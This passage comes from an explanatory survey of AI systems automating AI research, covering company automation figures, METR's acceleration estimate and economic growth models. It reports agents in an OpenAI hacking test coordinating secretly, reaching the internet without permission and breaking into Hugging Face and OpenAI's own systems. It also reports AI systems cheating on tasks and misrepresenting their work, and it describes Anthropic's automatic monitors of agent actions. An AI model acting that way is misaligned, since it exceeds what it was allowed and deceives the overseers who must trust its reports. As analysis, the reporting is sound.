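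Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research is better able than most fields to cope with this, because a model can change some code, measure the result, and learn from it.

### Work that has to happen in order

The equations above also assume that more researchers always help. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. But some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If a twentieth of the work has to be done in order and takes as long as it does now, no number of extra researchers can make research more than 20 times as fast overall.

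Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this concern to the usual way of predicting an explosion, which relies on past growth rates of software and research effort. Seeing a field triple its staff helps us predict the effect of tripling it again, but helps much less in predicting the effect of multiplying it by a thousand. Chan and colleagues make the same point about the mathematical models, citing a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell, and add that economists have mostly tested these models on growth of a few percent a year.

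Artificial researchers have an advantage when research is hard to do in parallel, because a company can run each one faster instead of running more of them. A system that thinks fifty times as fast as a person can get through a chain of difficult steps much sooner, unless one of the steps is a long experiment. Limits on parallel work therefore look most serious when combined with limits on how fast experiments can run.

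### Training time and the shape of an explosion

The longest step in AI research is usually training a new AI model. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it. They treat progress as continuous, as if each improvement immediately made all the artificial researchers better. In practice, many improvements take effect only once the next AI model is trained.

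By the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles in efficiency about every two weeks. If artificial researchers improved only when a new model arrived, once every three months, the average pace of progress would take about three years to rise tenfold, rather than about a year and a half, with the same λ, β and initial growth rate. The later models would each be far more efficient than the one before, and the last would be more than fifty times as efficient as its predecessor.

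Companies could shorten the wait by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by training new models faster with more efficient methods. Some feedback loops already take only seconds, because an AI system can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, that quickly. But Ord thinks the gains from this would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

He also proves that progress can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Infinitely many generations fit into a limited time if each takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. If every generation takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so progress could be extraordinarily fast but not infinite. The generation time must also shrink quickly enough. If it falls to a half, a third, a quarter of its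 initial length and so on, the total time grows without limit.

Few people expect infinite progress anyway, so the proof matters mainly for what it suggests about the real limits. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring the generation time close to zero, and he describes an explosion in four phases:

1. Software improves exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
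3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Software approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

On this account, self-sustaining acceleration is a temporary phase between a slow exponential and a fast one. Its effect depends on the difference between the two growth rates and on the height of the ceiling. The ceiling might be well below the physical limits of intelligence, because possible improvements to today's chips, neural networks or training data might run out first. An explosion might also start from a system with a weakness that it could not correct in its successors.

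Ord warns that a rising growth rate would not show whether AI was on a path to infinity, though some people would conclude that it was. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, that growth would fit a path that never reaches infinity just as well as one that does.

Some of these uncertainties would shrink quickly if companies published more. Ord wants them to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers. That breakdown would allow much better estimates of r and of how far researchers can substitute for chips. AI companies already have most of this information, but what they publish is incomplete and varies between companies.

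## What AI companies' records and outside tests show

In 2026 AI companies began to publish some of the data that outside researchers had asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI released figures on how much of their research AI does, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and has probably sped up the company's progress a good deal. But people still choose the research questions, and both companies have held back their newest models while working to make them safer.

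### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. The 80% figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

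This measure has little room left to rise, and it doesn't show whether an AI runs a research project or only writes the code an engineer asks for. The amount of code is no better a guide. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records,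 and used its own models to make the ratings.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26% that Claude led and about two thirds in which AI worked under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

The 26% figure depends on how Anthropic divides its work into tasks and how much weight it gives each one. Claude also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software error. The engineer in charge thought those fixes would have taken a person four years. Jobs like this can raise Claude's share of the work without replacing anything researchers used to do.

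One of OpenAI's goals was to build an AI "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Because people would direct or supervise both systems, reaching even the second goal would not show that progress no longer depends on human researchers.

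OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By OpenAI's definition, an intern should manage some tasks several times that long, and the company says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

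In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day its researchers worked, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. Very little of what the agents wrote was about high-level planning.

The table compares these measures with what they would show if AI did the research without people.

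| Measure | Latest figure in 2026 | If AI did the research without people |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% (May) | Close to 100%, which is also possible with people making every decision |
| Anthropic's research work at AL4 | 26% (August) | Close to zero, because the work would have moved to AL5 |
| Anthropic's research work at AL5 | None (August) | Close to 100% |
| OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human intervention | Over half (to July) | Close to zero, even for projects lasting months |

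In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. Changes in this share would tell us more than its level, because training large models takes a lot of computing power even when people do all the thinking.

All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves, and AI models did some of the grading. Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, so the figures can't show which company is closer to automating its research.

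### Whether AI has sped up progress

AI could do most of the work at a company without making the company's models improve any faster. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic would cross this threshold when AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August, it reported that its models had not reached the threshold.

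Anthropic then gave METR access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main evidence is an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast, but it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

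METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, slightly less than a doubling. But researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so its full effect is larger than this comparison suggests. The estimate is far too uncertain to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

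If the index rises twice as steeply as before but continues in a straight line, progress has sped up only once, which does not by itself amount to self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR later put it at 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The difference therefore doesn't show that the pace rose between the two estimates.

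METR points out other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the speed-up AI caused.

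METR's judgement is still better evidence than the opinions of Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

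Weak links could explain part of the gap between the two figures. If AI made 45% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go 1.7 times as fast. But employees may have overestimated the benefit.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold in November. In a safety document dated 9 November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In a filing with the US financial regulator on 10 November, before selling shares to the public, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), who quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

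METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has a reason to say they crossed it, since investors may like the idea that its research is speeding up, and a reason to say they didn't, since crossing it commits the company to expensive precautions.

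The speed-up surprised some specialists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Those 12 months also end before 2028, when Todd expects chips to start becoming scarce.

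### Open-ended research

AI does best at research when it can measure its own success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code for training a small AI as much as possible. The code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so it is a poor guide to how much real training would speed up. The comparison with people is still fair because they worked on the same task.

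Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

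In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no built-in score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The papers' original authors graded the results, which avoided conference peer review, a process Kirgis and colleagues consider overloaded and too dependent on chance.

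The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original authors rejected both papers. A second attempt at one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

Two papers are a very small sample, since a system that succeeded at half of all such projects would fail at both a quarter of the time. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. The agents had no supervisor to tell them when an approach was failing, whereas researchers at AI companies regularly redirect theirs. The study is therefore better evidence against fully autonomous research than against a large speed-up from AI that works with people. Anthropic's newest internal models are also more capable than the one Kirgis and colleagues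 tested.

Another Anthropic study tests judgement more directly. Staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared this suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026.

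Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people made poor decisions. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If poor and good decisions were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion in about 42% of cases. If good decisions were more common, the figure would be lower. Claude might be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed its advice would probably do worse.

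Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It describes choosing a direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that, and AI did everything else in almost no time, research would go more than ten times as fast. METR's estimate is far lower. Much of the remaining time must therefore go on other things, such as waiting for experiments, correcting AI systems and checking their work.

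GPT-6 also still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. A false report of success can be worse than a failure, because other researchers may build on it before anyone notices.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations how they expected automation to proceed. Seventeen described a similar path. AI would first speed up programming while people still had to oversee everything. It would then take over parts of research projects while people set the overall direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. One professor expected that at this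 last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try hard to remove people from the process. By its own figures, Anthropic is somewhere in the middle of this path.

The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, just before the acceleration that METR found. One of their predictions has held up well. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep more of their best research models for internal use, and in 2026 METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models more capable than any available to the public.

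### Whether human review is the limiting step

Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck because its engineers now produce so much more of it. If an engineer used to spend one day a week reviewing other people's code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight days a week. The engineer would have to read less closely or let AI do some of the reviewing.

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it joins the main codebase. Looking back, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. That would have been a real improvement, since its engineers had missed those bugs, but most would still have got through. When the same model writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may also share some of the programmer's blind spots.

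People already see only a tiny part of what Anthropic's agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, which works out to over 20,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic checks, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases (about one in 2,000 flagged records) to human reviewers.

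At this scale, human review limits research only if the company insists on it. Anthropic could remove the bottleneck by trusting Claude's reviews, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. Whether that would be safe depends on how often the automatic systems miss something serious. The number of blocked actions doesn't measure this, because it includes only what the systems caught.

Review has become harder to keep up with, and Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. A different bottleneck has eased at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 because coding agents could give the same help, and one team stopped holding the sessions. If AI keeps taking over such tasks, the remaining delays will increasingly come from decisions people don't want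 to delegate and from a shortage of computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### When safeguards set the pace

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking hacking tests, each supposedly working alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some of the work then resumed under stricter controls, but other parts were still on hold when OpenAI described the pause in September.

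OpenAI had enough researchers and chips to continue, so neither limited how fast it worked during those weeks. Until 6 August, it mostly used its experiments on models in the class of Astra, its most capable model, to test new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research systems. The computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction therefore slowed work on the most dangerous model but did very little to slow research as a whole. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the computing power OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

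Anthropic has delayed its next model, although no incident prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company has moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards (Dima, *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, 2026).

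If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 11. The six-week delay sets the company back by less than that, because its staff can continue other research while they wait.

Anthropic also has a rule that a model that advances the frontier can't be used for research on future models until 14 days after its training, except for safety research. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Such a wait would set a minimum for Ord's generation time.

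METR found that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, about one every six weeks. If each model had to help build the next, and a rule required a 14-day wait before it could start, a six-week cycle would become a third longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make the cycle two and a half to three times as long. Even a 60-day wait would limit developers to six generations a year, however fast training became. The rule would matter less if older models were almost as useful for research, since they could keep working during the wait.

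Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without saying how to control the officials who would enforce the limit. He also thinks such rules favour large companies that can afford the lawyers. For now, Anthropic's limits are voluntary and apply to no other company. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead.

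## How authors describe the years after research is automated

Unless safeguards hold it back, AI may eventually do nearly all AI research and much other research. Some authors expect a century of technological progress in the decade that follows. Others expect economic growth of only about 2.5% a year in 50 years. They disagree about how fast discoveries could come, how soon they would change the physical world, and how much people would still decide.

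### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Effective compute in AI training grows about tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that companies could use gains of that size to run a model of fixed ability on a tenth of the computing power. The computing power available for running models also grows 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers they could run would grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400% a year, 600 times the growth rate for human researchers.

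This growth matters little while AI does little research. It starts to dominate once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, which they think likely within two decades. They then calculate how much research effort it would take to make progress ten times as fast for a decade. With λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4, effort has to jump about 22-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual rate, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

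Critics object that the comparison counts chips and better algorithms as extra AI researchers but ignores the faster computers and better tools that human researchers also get every year. The objection is valid for the figure of 600 but makes little difference to the argument. If each human researcher became 50% more productive every year, human research effort would grow by 56% a year, and AI effort would still grow more than 40 times as fast. One of the two authors replied to a critic but did not address this point. He agreed that the trends in computing might not last, and thought that progress was unlikely to be ten times as fast across the board by 2030.

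The need for experiments is a bigger problem for the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for it by treating research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment, and by raising the effort required to 10,000-fold. But they combine the two in a Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough thinking can always make up for too few laboratories. If thinking is a poor substitute for laboratories, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited thinking raises research effort only 3.3-fold until someone builds more laboratories. Progress would then be about 2.5 times as fast, rather than ten times.

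They reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments, replace others with simulations, and get more out of old data. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories. And because progress is averaged across fields, mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine did not advance. That may be true, but most people would expect a century of progress to include new medicines.

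MacAskill and Moorhouse are less confident about how many researchers can usefully work at once. Philip Trammell suggested a version of the model in which extra researchers gradually run out of things to do in parallel. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that their case is no longer clear under this assumption.

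Dario Amodei also expects progress to be about ten times as fast, but his claim is about biology and medicine, where experiments matter most. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields into five to ten years, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century". It would begin once companies could run millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

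He does not expect it to go much faster, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Some data do not exist yet, and some systems are too complex for anyone to predict. Laws and habits also slow the use of inventions that work, as happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight. He thinks intelligence can eventually get around many of these obstacles.

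Amodei expects as much as a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that researchers could have made some of them far sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. He also argues that clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The first COVID vaccines worked very well and got through trials in under a year.

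This argument is strongest for treatments with large, quick effects. Amodei also suggests human lifespans might double to about 150 years. Nobody could confirm that in a decade, except through indirect signs such as changes in the blood, and doctors would first have to learn which signs to trust.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggests that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. Yet he expects life to feel ordinary to the people living through this change, because each advance soon seems normal. In the 2030s, he expects, people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He gives no calculation, so the essay is more useful for imagining how rapid progress might feel than for judging how likely it is. His prediction that AI would produce new insights in 2026 has largely come true in mathematics.

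Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are more cautious about the pace. In *From AGI to ASI*, they study four ways AI might go from matching one person to outperforming large organisations: larger models, new methods, many AI systems working together, and AI that improves itself. They expect growth to follow an S-curve, because physical limits and other frictions usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when those frictions would take effect, since the automation of AI research has only just begun.

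Progress might slow if each equal gain in ability took ten times as much computing power as the last, because even exponential growth in computing would then bring only steady improvement. More advanced models might also cost much more to run, and progress could be held up by tasks that still needed people or by shortages of data.

Even if the best models stopped improving, today's AI abilities would become very cheap to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They therefore think society may face a series of large changes instead of a single one. They also warn that an AI far more capable than people might not be able to cure ageing.

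### Robots that build robots

A company can copy better software in minutes, but somebody has to build better machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how AI might speed up physical production in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With present-day physical technology, the whole system could double about once a year.
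3. Microscopic machines build copies of themselves, as living things do, and double in days or weeks.

The first stage seems optimistic. Even if every office worker moved to physical work, the physical workforce would probably grow no more than a few-fold, so much of a tenfold rise would have to come from better methods and equipment. The third stage depends on a technology that nobody has built, and the main argument for it is that organisms already reproduce this quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fruit flies, which have brains and can move about, can double their total mass in less than a week.

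They also make two rough estimates relevant to the second stage. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it works day and night, it might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. If automated factories take two years to build an equal number of new ones, and three quarters of them are doing so at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

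The first estimate assumes that the work keeps its present value. As robots multiplied, competition among them would lower the price of their work. At a fifth of today's wages, the same robot would bring in $25,000 a year after costs and take four years to pay for itself. Cheaper robots would offset some of this decline. If their price fell by 20% with each doubling of the total number built, as solar panel prices have, mass production could make them more than 95% cheaper.

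Raw materials might slow the process too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using solar power to produce 100 times as much energy as today would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and estimated resources. They expect miners to use poorer ores and engineers to find substitutes, which is plausible but would take time.

For now, robots are the main obstacle. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Similarly, Altman imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the old way before the robots take over the mines, trucks and factories. Until then, growth in robot production would depend on human workers.

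### How one slow task limits growth

Suppose an economy spends 90% of its money on tasks that AI can do and 10% on tasks that only people can do. From then on, productivity doubles every year in the first group and rises by 1% a year in the second. Nobody changes jobs, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If output starts at 1, then after t years it is:

Y = 1 / (0.9/2^t + 0.1/1.01^t)

| Year | Output | Growth over the previous year | Share of spending on human tasks |
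|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 10% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 38% | 63% |
| 6 | 9.2 | 14% | 87% |
| 8 | 10.4 | 5% | 96% |
| 10 | 10.9 | 2% | 99% |

The automated tasks become so cheap that almost all spending goes to the slow ones, and growth falls towards 1% a year. Letting people move to the slow tasks would raise output further, but growth would still fall towards 1%.

Both sides can find support in this example. The slow tasks stop the boom, but within five years output passes 7.2 times its starting level, as much as an economy growing at 2% a year achieves in a century. How high output gets depends on the slow tasks' initial share of spending. If that share had been half instead of a tenth, output would have little more than doubled in the decade.

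It also depends on the elasticity, σ. If the slow tasks never improve and start with a share w of spending, the most that output can rise is:

(1/w)^(σ/(1−σ))

With w at 10%, the limit is a tenfold rise when the elasticity σ is 0.5, but only a 2.7-fold rise when σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. They apply the formula to a world in which machines do, at no cost, every task that people now do at a computer. These tasks account for about a third of US output, and automating them would raise output by less than 20%. The gain would be nearly 90% with the higher elasticity that Tadepalli uses for research, 0.61.

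### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

In their full model, new ideas improve the machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They focus on a case in which the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Whether growth then explodes depends on:

Φ = r · (θL + θK · s/(1 − s))

The returns to research effort, r, are one third. θL and θK are the percentages by which 1% more ideas raises the productivity of people and of machines, and s is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. If Φ (phi) is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at:

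g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that Φ is 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of the American private business sector since 1950. Growth then rises very slowly, reaching 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the American computer industry, their estimate of Φ is 2.06. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

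The slow future is closer to an explosion than it looks from its growth rates. If population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 eventually leads to growth of 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. A Φ of 0.90 eventually leads to 9%. But the model assumes that population keeps growing by 1% a year forever, which no longer looks likely. If population stopped growing, the model's long-run growth rate would be zero. Automation at its historical pace would then raise incomes for a long time, but it would not remove the limit on human research.

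The fast future is already behind schedule. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, and the US economy grew more slowly than that every year from 2022 to 2025. The scenario could still hold with a later start.

These draft figures have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey thinks weak links largely explain the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites a version of the paper in which growth in the fastest scenario rises to 13% by 2040.

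The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then. He disputes the model's pace of automation but not its structure, because the elasticity hardly matters once no weak link depends on human labour. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers by about 2030 at any physical work the economy needs for growth. If he is right, machines could take over most of the remaining 19% within a decade or two.

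He relies partly on METR's time horizons, which he thinks will generalise to physical work. This inference is weak because METR measures work done at a computer, and robots also need reliable hands, batteries and spare parts. But he is right that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much programming, so they can't show whether AI has broken the old trend.

Davidson and his co-authors think that automating new tasks fast enough could outweigh weak links. They argue in World Commerce Review that the choice of tasks matters too. In their model, which leaves out weak links, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

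*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, concludes that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI takes over nearly all work. It considers the weak-links objection, that the remaining human tasks would limit growth, fairly weak because output could rise enormously before reaching that limit. But it advises against high confidence because the models predict growth far faster than any economists have observed.

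### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, their adoption by individuals, and the reorganisation of firms and institutions around them. They think AI companies could make very rapid progress on methods while the later steps still take decades.

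The main historical example authors use is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. AI may require similar changes. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients also has to decide who checks the results, who is liable for mistakes, and how its doctors should now spend their time.

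Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some knowledge comes only from using a product in the real world. Self-driving cars could handle most roads long before they were safe enough to carry passengers without a driver, and engineers found many of the remaining problems by driving millions of miles. When mistakes can kill people, developers have to expand a product's use slowly, however capable the software is.

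Early evidence on jobs fits this account. A large study of 11 occupations in Denmark found that AI chatbots had changed workers' earnings and hours by less than 1%. But it covered roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI systems could do much less on their own.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project reply that doctors, lawyers and others in supposedly cautious professions started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. AI companies have adopted the technology even faster, and AI now writes much of their code. Research could therefore speed up inside a few companies while hospitals and factories change slowly, which is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the wider economy.

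In a later joint essay in Asterisk, the two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that an AI that reached that level soon would not be a normal technology. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is near and how much power it would have if people kept control of the institutions around it.

### What people would still decide

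Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones warns that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its dangers. Large gains require machines to take over almost every task, whereas someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

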